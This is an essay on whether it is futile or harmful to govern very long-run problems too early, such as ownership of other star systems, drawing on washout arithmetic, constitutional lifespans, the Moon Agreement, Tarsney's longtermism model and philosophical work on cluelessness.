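# Whether Governing Very Long-Run Problems Too Early Is Futile or Harmful

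## Governing a problem before it is understood

Governments and other bodies sometimes make rules for problems that lie generations ahead, and people who study politics, law and ethics disagree about when this is wise. One example is the ownership of other star systems, which nobody yet has the technology to settle. *Space governance*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, lists as an open research question whether to set rules now on who can claim regions far outside the solar system. The argument for acting now is that the first claims might be permanent. But rules written today may have lost all force by the time anyone needs them, or may lock in a worse answer than later people would have chosen.

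In one sense, states decided in 1967 whether they could claim territory around other stars, mostly without meaning to. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, published by UNOOSA (the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs), bars "national appropriation by claim of sovereignty" in outer space. Haqq-Misra (2023), in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, reads this as covering the stars too, because the wording makes no distinction between regions of space. On that reading, the treaty's 110 parties have accepted a rule about other stars, although its drafters had more immediate concerns, including Soviet or American expansion into space during the Cold War. The rule is also incomplete, because no state may annex a planet but a mission may still use what it finds there, and the line between using and owning is unclear.

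Premature governance means adopting a rule before anyone knows enough to tell whether it helps, when a better-informed choice would still be possible later. Acting on limited knowledge isn't premature if waiting would remove the chance to choose, though it may still be a gamble.

### Governance and long-run problems

Düvel and Schmidt (2026) compare two definitions of governance. Francis Fukuyama's covers only what governments do, which is to make rules, enforce them and deliver services. Kooiman's covers any arrangement through which public and private actors try to solve a societal problem. Düvel and Schmidt choose the narrow definition because they want to know what states owe to future people. That definition leaves out too much for outer space, where a pact among launch companies could steer settlement as firmly as a statute. The broader sense suits such cases better. In that sense,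 governance means making and upholding rules, institutions or shared norms that bind or steer many actors, whether states or others do it. Research alone, such as a paper on property in space, is not governance because it binds nobody.

A long-run problem is one whose main effects fall more than a human generation after the choices that cause or could prevent them. Writers differ on the exact length. The Oxford political scientist Thomas Hale, who calls these "long problems" in a 2024 book of that name, told Maertens (2024), in *Governing long problems*, that cause and effect must span more than one generation. A review of the book in the Stanford Social Innovation Review quotes "more than one human lifetime" and complains that Hale spreads his definition over several pages. Sprinz (2009), in *Long-Term Environmental Policy*, sets the minimum at 25 years and counts a problem as long-term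 if either the damage or the remedy takes that long. Düvel and Schmidt set it at about 20. The choice of threshold could matter for pensions or bridges, but it doesn't matter for the stars.

### Hale's three difficulties

Hale gives three reasons why ordinary politics fails to deal with long problems, the first of which he calls the early action paradox. A long problem calls for action before anyone feels its effects, when those effects are uncertain and few people care about them. Milan (2024), in *Hale on why climate stability advocates are often confounded*, reproduces the passage of the book that explains the difficulty. An advocate has to take up an obscure cause that promises her no quick win. She must persuade enough organised interests to put it ahead of their own urgent business, get it onto a crowded political agenda, and then overcome or buy off its opponents. The opponents have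 an easier job because they can rally people around immediate costs. Even if she wins, she has to keep winning, possibly for decades, and her opponents can block her with a single victory.

The second difficulty is what Hale calls shadow interests. The people a problem hurts usually push hardest for a remedy, but the people a long problem will hurt do not exist yet. They depend on the living to guess what they would want and argue for it.

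The third is institutional lag. An institution has to be hard to change to have any effect, but the problem keeps changing. Hale's example is the United Nations climate regime, which still uses a 1992 definition of the industrialised countries. The Blavatnik School of Government (2024), where Hale teaches, describes the task as balancing durability and adaptability.

Hale thinks governments can manage long problems and is not sceptical about early action. He points to devices governments already use, such as independent central banks and the commissioner for future generations in Wales. But a sceptic could still use his list to argue against acting early. If supporters must defend a rule for generations and opponents need to win only once, early rules look fragile, and because of institutional lag, those that survive may be out of date.

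Ownership of the stars may partly escape the early action paradox, because hardly anyone alive stands to lose by it. 80,000 Hours argues that any one nation is less likely than humanity as a whole to last until a given date, so nations care less about the very far future and can be generous in negotiating over it, though the guide adds that this may not hold in practice. The space treaties offer mixed evidence. States accepted Article II, which required them to give up little. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would have obliged spacefaring states to share their gains under a new international authority, and only a handful of states ratified it, none of them spacefaring. Haqq-Misra counts that obligation among the reasons it failed. States seem willing to sign rules about distant places while the rules demand no sacrifice, and presumably they will be just as ready to drop them once they do.

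### Where climate change stops being a guide

Hale's leading case is climate change, which is easier to govern than the stars in that people know how it works. A good part of the carbon dioxide from the first coal of the Industrial Revolution is still in the atmosphere and still warming it, and today's emissions will do the same to later generations. Plenty remains uncertain, including whether some carbon-removal technologies will ever be economical, but governments know that limiting warming means limiting the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.

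People who have to govern a problem before they understand it still know something about the consequences of delay. *All distant problems are not created equally*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, describes global warming as a "long-lag" problem, which requires people to project far ahead and act before all the information is in. Düvel and Schmidt use delay to distinguish problems that need sustained governance from those that don't. A country could let its bridges decay and then spend heavily to replace them. That would be more expensive and dangerous than regular maintenance, but it would still be possible. With climate change, waiting can make the remedy impossible.

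Nobody knows whether a bad rule for settling the stars could be amended later. In one future described by 80,000 Hours, settlement spreads slowly over a century or longer, which would probably leave time to amend it. In another, people launch many self-replicating probes at once, and the values and rules sent with them stay fixed for an extraordinarily long time. It is also unknown whether the settlers would be biological humans or digital minds. Nor is it known whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage between stars, which affects what owning a star could mean. *On owning galaxies*, a post hostile to this kind of planning, attributes it to "a huge lack of imagination for the future".

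Even a firm defender of long-term governance would hesitate to govern star ownership now. Düvel and Schmidt count a problem as long-term only if people can foresee it today, which means that science can assign it a probability or that it occurs in a plausible scenario. Star ownership qualifies, if at all, under the second criterion. They defend a duty to govern only where a problem endangers basic rights and some feasible, proportionate response has a sufficient chance of working. They consider climate change a strong candidate, but nobody has yet identified such a response for star ownership.

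Part of the trouble is that "we don't know" can describe several situations. One is risk, where people know the possible outcomes and can put defensible probabilities on them. For example, 80,000 Hours puts the chance of an extinction-level supernova or gamma-ray burst striking Earth this century at far less than one in a million. A planner can use that estimate to weigh the danger against others.

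Deep uncertainty exists when the parties do not know or cannot agree on the probabilities, the causal model or the value of the outcomes. Sprinz takes the core of this definition from the decision researcher Robert Lempert and gives the example of the price of carbon offsets if the world were to halve its emissions over fifty years. Nobody has any record of predicting this price, and it would vary with the policies that governments picked. Lempert's definition covers only the model and its inputs, but disagreement about value belongs in it too, because people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether an outcome is good. For example, *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects to a scenario in which the distribution of wealth before advanced AI is locked in as permanent property rights over galaxies, even though the poorest people in that scenario are rich by the standards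 of 2026.

Unawareness means not having thought of some of the possible outcomes or options. Sprinz points out that no complete inventory of species exists, so some may die out before anyone learns that they existed. Suppose one of them was a plant that would have made a useful drug. Any estimate of the cost of clearing its forest would have left out that drug, however wide the margins of error. A careful planner can suspect that such losses happen and leave some room for them, but cannot say what they are. Star ownership probably involves a good deal of unawareness. Planners know that they don't know the future carbon price, whereas the best way to share out a galaxy may be one that nobody has proposed.

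### Four possible responses

Someone with the power to act on a problem that is not yet understood can do nothing, pay for research, adopt a provisional rule or adopt a binding one.

Doing nothing leaves the existing rules in place and lets other people add to them. In 2015 the United States passed a law recognising its citizens' ownership of the space resources they extract, and 80,000 Hours notes that Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have since passed their own. None of these laws is about other stars, and Article II of the Outer Space Treaty wasn't really about them either.

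Research produces knowledge without binding anyone. 80,000 Hours observes that the worry about locking in a bad framework hardly applies to cautious, exploratory research, unless readers mistake that research for something more confident. Düvel and Schmidt go further and argue that states have a duty to support research into institutions for long-term governance.

A provisional rule carries its own terms for review, expiry or repeal. *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay from Forethought, a research group concerned with the long-run future, suggests that new space laws could include a clause making any claim to resources outside the solar system conditional on international agreement. Such a clause might meet little resistance. The essay also proposes that major new laws should lapse unless lawmakers reauthorise them after a set period, perhaps 20 years. Combining the two proposals would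 make the clause a provisional rule, because lawmakers would have to vote every couple of decades on whether to keep it.

People who make a binding rule mean it to be permanent, or at least very hard to repeal. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes an extreme example. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI with overwhelming power over the colony the probe founded. The AI would stop the colonists from seizing other people's property, endangering the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale, and no further probe could leave without a copy of it. The paper acknowledges that this would be a lock-in event, meaning that its effects would be very hard to reverse for a very long time, and that too broad a code could close off moral progress. It therefore proposes postponing the final code until after careful reflection and letting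 legitimate authorities send out updates. So even here the advocates want to settle only part of the question soon. They are confident that colonies should not govern themselves entirely, but much less confident about what the code should contain.

### The two objections

The futility objection takes two forms. The first is that an early rule will wash out, meaning that it will lose its influence as later decisions or events override it. 80,000 Hours thinks washout is more likely the further off serious settlement is. The second grants that the rule may have effects for a very long time, but holds that no one today has grounds for saying whether those effects would be good. Neither claim has to be certain to support the objection. 80,000 Hours says of washout that a low enough chance of lasting influence already makes other problems a better use of effort.

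The harm objection is that an early rule leaves the world worse off than a later rule, or no rule, would have. The choice of comparison matters because a ban on claiming stars might be much better than a scramble for them and still be worse than the scheme people would have designed two centuries later. 80,000 Hours notes that the later scheme counts against the early ban only if later people are likely to have better ideas and would have a similar opportunity to act on them. The ban must also hinder them. If they could have replaced it without difficulty, it did no damage beyond any it did in the meantime. Most of the worry is therefore about foreclosure, in which a present decision removes a future option.

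A rule whose effects disappear completely cannot do lasting harm, so the same rule cannot be both entirely futile and lastingly harmful. A critic can still argue that a rule will probably disappear and that, if it survives, it will probably be a bad one.

Each objection applies to a particular rule at a particular time. Hindustan Times' *No country owns the Moon* reports that Donald Trump posted "The Moon Is Ours" in September 2026. By then 71 countries had signed the Artemis Accords, American-led guidelines that allow signatories to extract lunar resources without claiming territory, and NASA had already picked companies to collect lunar material. A rule on lunar mining could turn out badly, but there would be somebody to govern from the day it took effect. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, which covers the Moon, also covers the planets of Alpha Centauri, where there is nobody to govern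 and the case for waiting is far stronger.

Neither objection implies that people should never govern such problems. Someone can think that a star-ownership code written today would be futile but a lunar mining code is overdue, or reject a permanent code as harmful but support one that lapses after 20 years. To justify never governing, a critic would have to show that every possible rule would be futile or harmful at every date, even just before the probes leave. Waiting also runs into the control dilemma, because by the time people know what a rule should contain, they may no longer be able to impose it.

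## Whether early rules last long enough to matter

Fin Moorhouse, who wrote the 80,000 Hours guide to space governance, puts washout first among the arguments against working on the subject. A rule made now can help or hurt the settlers of other stars only if people still follow it when the settlers set out. Before then, many legislatures, courts and treaty conferences will have the power to override it. Each has some chance of doing so, and the total chance grows over the years, so the rule's expected effect (its size multiplied by the probability that it happens) is small. The first two steps are hard to deny, though rules that leave something behind when they lapse are a complication. The last step depends on numbers, and Moorhouse doesn't claim to know how long early efforts will last.

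Moorhouse's guide says that very powerful AI might override most early rules at once, by upending the political order and bringing new space technology within a short time. Such AI may well arrive before anyone settles widely beyond Earth, because settlement looks very difficult without that kind of automation. Critics have argued to Moorhouse that a superintelligent AI that shares human aims could quickly redo any earlier thinking about space settlement, and that space law will hardly matter if people build one that doesn't share them. Moorhouse grants that few early precedents would survive such an upheaval, though he puts the chance above zero. He adds that anyone certain that none would survive should be just as sceptical about other attempts to improve governance or people's values.

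The critics can fairly reply that a reform that helps people today has done some good even if AI later undoes it, whereas a rule for settlements that begin in 80 or 200 years does no good until then. Washout is therefore a much stronger objection to long-run rules than to ordinary ones.

### The arithmetic of survival

Suppose the chance that someone overrides a rule is r every year. The rule then lasts t years with probability (1 − r)^t. If r is 1%, the rule has a 37% chance of lasting a century and a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years.

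A 1 per cent chance each year that a rule will end isn't a harsh assumption. It gives the rule an even chance of lasting 69 years, and the Outer Space Treaty has lasted only 59 so far.

Under the formula, a rule's value also depends heavily on when the problem arrives. If settlement spreads slowly and the important decisions come in a thousand years, a rule with a 1% yearly risk is close to worthless. But if self-replicating probes leave in 50 years and carry their instructions permanently, the rule has to last only until the launch, and at the same yearly risk it has a 61% chance of doing so. After the launch nobody may be able to override it, so r could fall almost to zero. Someone who expects an early launch can therefore accept the whole argument and still think a rule is worth making.

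Nobody knows what r is, and that uncertainty greatly changes the estimated chance that a rule will survive in the long run. Suppose a planner is 99% sure that r is 1% a year but allows a 1% chance that it is only 0.01%. Her estimate of the rule's chance of lasting a century stays at about 37%. But at the lower r, a rule has a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, so her overall estimate for a thousand years is about 0.9%, nearly all of it from the 1% chance that r is lower. That is some 200 times higher than if she were certain that r was 1%.

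A planner has to work out the chance of survival under each rate and then average those chances. It is easy to average the rates first instead, which gives about 0.99% a year and a thousand-year survival chance of 0.005%. That chance is too low because nearly all the rules that last a thousand years are durable ones.

This helps the defender of early rules less than it seems. A 0.9% chance is still small, and it depends almost entirely on the planner's guess that there was a 1% chance of a very durable rule. If she had guessed one in a million, doubt would have made almost no difference. To do better than guessing, she needs evidence of how long rules last.

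### What happens to constitutions

National constitutions are a natural test of whether early rules last, because people write them to outlast the government of the day. 80,000 Hours offers the US Constitution as a hopeful precedent for a founding document in space because it has survived while the country's population grew more than a hundredfold, but that constitution is very unusual.

In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) set out to record every major constitutional change from 1789 to 2006 in every independent state except the United Kingdom. A document counted if it called itself a constitution or basic law, claimed to be the country's highest law, or set up or suspended a branch of government. If politicians changed the text by following its own amendment procedure, the researchers treated it as the same constitution. If politicians ignored that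 procedure and wrote a new constitution, the researchers treated the old one as having ended. By that test, the American Constitution replaced the Articles of Confederation rather than amended them, because its framers disregarded the Articles' amendment procedure.

The census found 792 constitutional systems. Countries had replaced 518 of them and formally suspended another 82, and 192 were still in force. The researchers used a survival model, which also counts the years that constitutions still in force have already lasted. Averaging only the constitutions that had ended would make constitutions look shorter-lived than they are. The researchers estimated that more than half of constitutions will not last twenty years.

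Two other figures from the same project are broadly similar to the 2007 estimate. The abstract of another version of *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* gives a mean of 17 years, and a university summary of the three researchers' 2009 book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, gives a median of 19. The publisher's description of the book gives a median of 9, which is much harder to reconcile with the 2007 estimate.

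A median lifespan of nineteen years corresponds to a yearly risk of ending of about 3.6%. If a rule about the stars faced the same risk, it would have a 16% chance of lasting 50 years, a 2.6% chance of lasting a century, and about a one in seven quadrillion chance of lasting a thousand years.

But constitutions don't all face the same risk. Ginsburg and Melton later counted only 14 that had reached the age of 100, out of about 900 ever enacted, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014). That fraction understates their durability, since a constitution written in 1960 hasn't had the chance to turn 100. At a constant risk of 3.6% a year, fewer than one in a thousand would reach 200, so the expected number of survivors would be below one even if all 900 had been enacted two centuries ago. Yet the American and Norwegian constitutions have both lasted that long. Some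 constitutions must therefore be far sturdier than the average, which gives a planner some grounds for allowing a chance of a low r, but none for assuming that her own rule will have one.

Elkins and colleagues argue that the main threat to a constitution is a leader who finds it in the way. Brazil's constitution barred Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so in 1937 he declared the three-year-old document void and issued another. Wars and other crises make this more tempting. A leader is less likely to try it if other people will resist, which they do more readily when the public helped make the constitution. A leader may also leave the constitution in place if it is easy to amend. The researchers found that flexible amendment procedures and legitimacy at adoption are both associated with longer-lasting constitutions, and that such features can add decades.

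Making an early rule rigid may not help it last. The Local reports that Ginsburg and Melton gave flexibility as the main reason Norway's constitution has lasted so long. But a document that survives because people keep changing it may no longer contain the rule its drafters cared about.

How long a text lasts is also only a rough guide to its influence. Germany's 1871 constitution gave 11 of its 78 articles to railways and the telegraph, and those articles would be of little use now even if the constitution were still in force. By contrast, Chile's 1980 constitution, which General Pinochet commissioned, stayed in force under democratic rule after his regime ended, with significant amendments. Replacing a constitution doesn't always change much either. The Dominican Republic has had 29 constitutions since 1844, yet Elkins and colleagues describe its government as authoritarian throughout.

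A bigger difficulty in applying these figures to space is that constitutions restrain people who are in power now, some of whom would like to be rid of them, while a ban on claiming other solar systems restrains nobody yet. It might go unchallenged for two centuries and then face its first serious opponents in the decade when ships are ready to leave, so the formula needs a second factor for the chance that the rule survives its first real test. Suppose the yearly risk of the rule ending is only 0.1% while it lies dormant, and its chance of surviving the test is 10%. After 200 years, the rule has an 82% chance of still being in force, but only an 8% chance of going on to restrain anybody. Long compliance with an untested treaty is therefore weak evidence that states will obey it once they can gain by breaking it.

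### The Moon Agreement

The states that the 1979 Moon Agreement was mainly meant to restrain never accepted it, so later generations had no need to override it.

The agreement declared the Moon's resources to be the common heritage of mankind. Its parties committed to creating an international regime for mining them once mining was about to become feasible. This postponed the hardest decisions until people knew more, which is roughly what a cautious critic of early governance would advise. But the agreement already included the duty to share.

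The Moon Agreement needed five ratifications to take effect and did not receive them until 1984. The United States, the Soviet Union and China never signed. France and India signed but did not ratify. Saudi Arabia joined in 2012, signed the American-led Artemis Accords in 2022, and gave notice about six months later that it would withdraw from the Moon Agreement. Its departure in January 2024 left 17 parties.

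The Moon Agreement is 42 years old and has outlasted most national constitutions, but it has hardly restrained anyone able to mine the Moon. The survival formula rests on an unstated assumption that a rule binds the people who matter from the start, so a planner who wants a realistic estimate should multiply the result by the chance that the rule does. That chance turned out to be close to zero for the Moon Agreement.

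States have written new rules around the existing international ones. 80,000 Hours explains recent national laws on space resources as attempts to clarify what those rules left unclear, and says that Luxembourg intended its law to set a precedent for the rest of the world. China and Russia have announced a joint lunar programme with its own governance framework, in effect a rival to the Artemis Accords. A United Nations working group is slowly looking for more common ground.

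The agreement's failure suggests that postponing the details of a rule won't make it succeed if the principle itself requires large concessions. But one case can't show how early rules fare in general, and this agreement required large concessions from the states with the most to lose.

### Tarsney's model

Even a small chance that a rule survives may be worth taking if enough depends on it, and the far future could contain an enormous number of people. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney built a model to find out whether the possible number of future people outweighs the low odds. Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on how their choices affect the far future.

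Tarsney looks at attempts to put the world into a better state and keep it there. Such an attempt has a lasting effect only if both the better state and the worse state it replaces are stable. If people would have made the improvement later anyway, making it early gains only the years in between. For example, if in 2030 countries ban claims on stars, but would otherwise have done so in 2150, the early ban makes no difference after 2150, even if it remains in force forever.

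A "nullifying event" is his term for an event after which the state of the world no longer depends on whether anyone made the original effort. For example, a later catastrophe would nullify an effort to prevent human extinction by destroying the civilisation that the effort had saved. The evolution of another intelligent species on Earth would also nullify it, because there would then be a civilisation even if humans had died out.

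In simplified notation, the expected value of the effort is

EV = p × ∫ V(t) e^(−rt) dt

The integral starts at t = 0, a thousand years from now, when Tarsney says the far future begins, and runs until the universe can no longer support life. The term p is how much the effort raises the probability that the world is in the better state at t = 0. V(t) is how much better that state is, per year, at time t. Nullifying events occur at rate r, and e^(−rt) is the chance that none has happened by time t. This is the continuous-time form of (1 − r)^t.

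If people settle the stars, V(t) grows. Settlers spreading in all directions at a steady speed fill a sphere, so the number of stars they reach increases roughly with the cube of time. Tarsney assumes they spread at a tenth of the speed of light, with an average of 300 million people per star. Exponential decay eventually outpaces cubic growth, however small r is, so the result depends on how much value accumulates before that happens.

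He then compares two grants of $1 million. One funds public health programmes in poor countries and would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life. The other aims to reduce the risk of extinction, and for it he picks a deliberately low p of two in a hundred trillion. He gets this figure by supposing that all human labour over the next thousand years could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point, and that $1 million buys two trillionths of that labour. The table gives the value of the extinction grant as a multiple of the health grant's.

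| Rate of nullifying events | If people settle the stars | If they stay on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100 years | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 1 per 1,000 years | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 per 10,000 years | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 per 100,000 years | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 per million years | 47 million | 0.01 |

With settlement, the two grants are equal when r is about 0.000135 a year, or one nullifying event every 7,400 years. Tarsney finds it plausible, though hardly obvious, that the true rate is lower. Without settlement, the break-even rate is about 0.000000012 a year, or one event every 83 million years, which he considers extremely demanding. A less pessimistic estimate of p would make both thresholds easier to meet.

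Doubt about r has the same effect here as in the simpler arithmetic, but much larger. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that people will settle the stars and, if they do, a one-in-a-thousand chance that nullifying events are as rare as one per million years. Those odds alone make the extinction grant worth at least 47 times as much as the health grant.

Tarsney is uneasy about relying on this argument because, on some plausible views of the future, nearly all the advantage could come from a combination of assumptions with a probability of one in a billion billion or less. Many people think expected-value reasoning has gone wrong if a chance that small determines what to do, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. Tarsney doesn't settle whether they are right. He concludes that the case for longtermism survives for someone willing to maximise expected value whatever the odds, but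 is less secure for everyone else.

Tarsney's numbers are about extinction, and the effects of a rule would probably not last as long. He expects r to be significantly higher for reforms of institutions or values, because later generations can more easily undo them, or adopt them if the first attempt fails. If a rule were as likely to end each year as an average constitution, its r would be more than 250 times the break-even rate, even with settlement. It would also have to survive the first thousand years before the model's clock started. The case for such a rule would have to rest on a tiny chance that it is extraordinarily durable, and Tarsney was uneasy about that kind of bet.

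A rule that shapes an irreversible event is the exception. If a treaty determined what instructions the first probes carried, it would still affect the settlements even if it lapsed the following year. The relevant r would then be the rate at which the settlements changed. The model gives a reason to direct early rules at such events, if anyone can identify them.

### Institutions, and what lapsed rules leave behind

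Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist political philosophy*, are more hopeful about institutions, by which they mean the formal and informal rules that shape how people deal with one another. They argue that concern for the far future makes more sense as a guide to building institutions than to individual action, such as deciding where to donate. One reason they give is scale, since the United States federal government spent roughly $6 trillion in 2022, far more than any philanthropist could. They also argue that institutions that work tend to persist because they work, and that new technology could make some institutions even more persistent, for example by letting a dictatorship use AI surveillance and life extension to stay in power.

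Barrett and Schmidt think institutions also ease the worry about fanaticism. A donor may have only a tiny chance of affecting the far future, but a government has a much better one, so its case for acting doesn't have to rest on tiny probabilities. They admit that the worry may return for someone trying to change what the government does. A single campaigner for a treaty on star ownership, for example, is in much the same position as a single donor.

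None of this contradicts Tarsney, who was comparing institutional reform with preventing extinction. A law can easily outlast the effects of a donation and still be far easier to reverse than human extinction. But Barrett and Schmidt expect institutions to last because people keep a working institution that benefits them, and that reason hardly applies to a star-ownership code. Nobody will benefit from such a code for a long time, so it will have few defenders when someone eventually wants to repeal it.

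Barrett and Schmidt's more useful point here concerns path dependence, in which past decisions narrow or shape later ones, so that an institution affects which institutions come after it. They cite Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's argument that inclusive economic systems often produce more inclusive politics, which in turn supports a more inclusive economy, while systems that extract wealth for an elite can reinforce themselves in the same way. Other researchers have traced present-day outcomes to causes hundreds or even thousands of years old, though Barrett and Schmidt also cite critical reviews of that work. If Barrett and Schmidt are right, a rule doesn't have to survive until the problem arrives, as the washout argument requires, because it may be enough for the rule to have influenced its successors.

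A good deal of a constitution seems to carry over when it is replaced. Elkins and colleagues compared texts on 92 features and found that a replacement constitution correlates with its predecessor at 0.53, while a constitution correlates with its own earlier text at 0.98 after a year of amendments. Some of the resemblance between old and new constitutions must come from features that most constitutions share, though.

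As a rough calculation, suppose countries replace their constitutions at the rate implied by a nineteen-year median, and each new text keeps half of what was left of the original. The half is only an illustration, because the correlation doesn't measure that share. On average, 16% of the original content would remain after a century, compared with a 2.6% chance that the original document was still in force. Inheritance of this kind halves the rate of decay, which matters a lot over a century, but after a thousand years only about one part in 80 million would remain. To have an effect for longer, a rule would have to start a self-reinforcing process, as in Acemoglu and Robinson's cycles, or settle something that nobody can later undo.

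A rule that has lost its force can also influence other countries, or lead later people to do the opposite. Brazil modeled its 1934 constitution, the one Vargas scrapped, on Germany's Weimar constitution, which the Nazis had already made powerless. The Articles of Confederation influenced the American Constitution largely through their defects. They gave the national government no power to raise taxes, and the experience helped persuade the framers to create a much stronger one. A lapsed rule for the stars might likewise persuade later people to do the opposite, so the people writing it would need to know whether others would imitate it or react against it, as well as how long its influence would last.

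## Whether anyone can know which way an early rule will push

A rule about other solar systems could last for thousands of years and still do more harm than good. A ban on national claims to them might prevent wars, but it might also discourage people from settling there, so that a later catastrophe on Earth kills everyone. Someone who can't weigh these possibilities can't use the ban to improve the far future, however long it lasts. Philosophers call this cluelessness, which means having no adequate grounds for judging whether an act's total long-run effect is good or bad.

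### Lenman's objection

Johann Kühberger, the music director at Passau cathedral, told his successor that as a boy he had saved Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. Mogensen (2019) retells the story in *Maximal cluelessness* to show how an act with good immediate consequences can have terrible ones later.

Lenman (2000), in *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, turned such cases into a general objection to consequentialism, the view that only consequences determine whether an act is right. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman*, the argument is that a great many acts, including trivial ones, help determine which people are born. Those people then act too, so the consequences anyone can foresee from an act are a tiny fraction of its total consequences.

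Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, explains why an act's effects probably don't fade with time, contrary to what the philosophers G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart had suggested. A man who stops to help an old lady across the road slightly delays her, himself and everyone they meet that day. Some of those people will conceive a child that night, and a delay of a few seconds is very likely to mean a different sperm and so a different child. Everything that child does is partly a consequence of the man's stopping, and the number of people affected grows with each generation.

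Holding or cancelling a treaty conference on the stars would change who is born in the same way. If Lenman's argument works against the treaty, it works equally well against helping the old lady, so it gives no reason to be warier of early rules than of everyday courtesy.

### Effects that cancel and effects that don't

Greaves agrees with Lenman that the unforeseen effects of an act will almost certainly not cancel out. If each of 10,000 independent effects is equally likely to make the world better or worse by one unit, the total will be, on average, about 80 units from zero. With more effects, it will tend to be further from zero.

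Unforeseeable effects can still cancel in expectation, which is what matters to someone making a decision. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. Greaves argues that the man should give the two stories equal probability. Their contributions to the expected value of helping then cancel exactly, leaving only the effects he can foresee.

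Lenman rejects this step because it relies on the principle of indifference, which says that people should give possibilities equal probabilities when they have no reason to think one is more likely than another. The principle can contradict itself. Someone who knows nothing about a book's colour might give red a probability of one half, because the book is either red or not, or one tenth, because she can think of ten colours. Greaves replies that this discredits only an unrestricted version of the principle. Doctors couldn't learn much from medical trials without some version of it. She admits that nobody knows how to state the right restrictions, but she thinks the principle clearly applies in the case of the old lady.

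She calls such cases simple cluelessness and thinks they are harmless. Complex cluelessness is more serious, and arises when someone has reasons to think that the unforeseen consequences of one act would tend to be substantially better, other reasons to think the same of the alternative, and no clear way to weigh them. Her main example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives may affect the size of the population for generations, and there are reasonable arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so nobody can assume that they balance.

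Greaves says that any large government policy decision has this structure, and a ban on claiming stars surely does. The arguments that it would prevent wars and that it would slow settlement rest on different facts, and one could easily be much stronger than the other. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a later discussion note, argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

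Greaves is tentative about how much complex cluelessness matters. People choose degree courses and jobs with good reasons on both sides and no obvious way to weigh them, and most use their judgement. She suspects that something would be wrong with anyone who froze every time. So perhaps donors who worry about bednets are overreacting too, or perhaps her three conditions don't capture what is bothering them. The comparison is less reassuring for a star treaty, because a student who picks the wrong course will usually find out within a year and can often switch, while the people who draft the treaty will be dead long before anyone knows how it turned out.

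### Mogensen's ranges of probability

The obvious reply to Greaves is to make a best estimate of every relevant probability and choose the option with the highest expected value. She allows that this may ultimately be right. Lewis (2023) points out in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* that Mogensen is harsher and calls it the "Naive Response". Mogensen thinks the evidence about long-run effects is too patchy to justify any single number, and that a rational person's beliefs should be correspondingly imprecise. He represents these beliefs as a set of probability functions that all fit the evidence.

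Suppose a ban on claiming stars will do either 100 units of good or 100 units of harm, and a planner's evidence doesn't favor any probability of success between 40% and 60% over another. The ban's expected value then ranges from −20 to +20. Under a rule that Mogensen considers too plausible to dismiss, she should prefer one option only if it has the higher expected value at every probability in her range. Neither the ban nor having no ban meets that test, so she has no ground for preferring either.

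If the two options were exactly equal, any small advantage would settle the choice, but here it may not. If the ban were also certain to produce 5 units of goodwill among the countries that signed it, its expected value would lie between −15 and +25, and the planner would still have no answer.

Mogensen compares two charities. Make-A-Wish spends an average of about $7,500 to give a seriously ill child a treat, such as a day as Batman's sidekick. The Against Malaria Foundation, by one estimate he cites, does as much good as preventing a young child's death for between $757 and $3,197. Yet he argues that someone who cares only about the total good need not prefer the Against Malaria Foundation, because nearly all the difference in expected value comes from long-run effects. He cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that reducing the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage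 point is worth at least a hundred million lives. If preventing malaria changes that risk even slightly, in either direction, the change could outweigh all the children saved.

Mogensen admits he can't prove that a rational person's probabilities must be spread widely enough to support his conclusion. Ignorance alone doesn't guarantee such a spread. Suppose someone draws a coin at random from an urn in which every biased coin has a partner with the opposite bias. She has no idea how her coin is biased, but she should still put the probability of each side at exactly one half. Mogensen relies on the intuition that long-run effects aren't like this, and says the burden of proof is on anyone who disagrees. That seems fair for a star treaty, since nobody has found a similar symmetry there.

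### Considerations nobody has thought of

The planner in these examples at least knows what could go right or wrong. Bostrom calls a point a "crucial consideration" if taking it into account would overturn the verdict on a plan. For example, a rule that gave every settler an equal share of a new solar system might look fair, but if the settlers were digital minds that could copy themselves, nearly everything would go to whoever made the most copies. A planner in 1967 would probably not have thought of that. Widening her range of probabilities wouldn't necessarily have helped, because she would have been unaware of the possibility rather than unsure how likely it was.

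DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that gaps like this undermine comparisons between strategies for improving the far future. Some outcomes have not occurred to anyone, and people can picture others only in outline. For example, "humans settle the galaxy" could describe a paradise or a slave empire.

DiGiovanni (2026) restated the argument a year later in *Cluelessness*, a post that shares its main title with Greaves's paper. He argues that to prefer one act to another for the sake of everyone who will ever exist, a person needs some reason to expect that an idealised version of herself, who could add up all the consequences, would rate the first higher. She has no such reason if her picture of the consequences is too coarse, and he thinks everyone's picture is too coarse when the consequences extend across the cosmos. He thinks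 everyday choices are different because people understand the relevant causes much better and have a record of success to go on.

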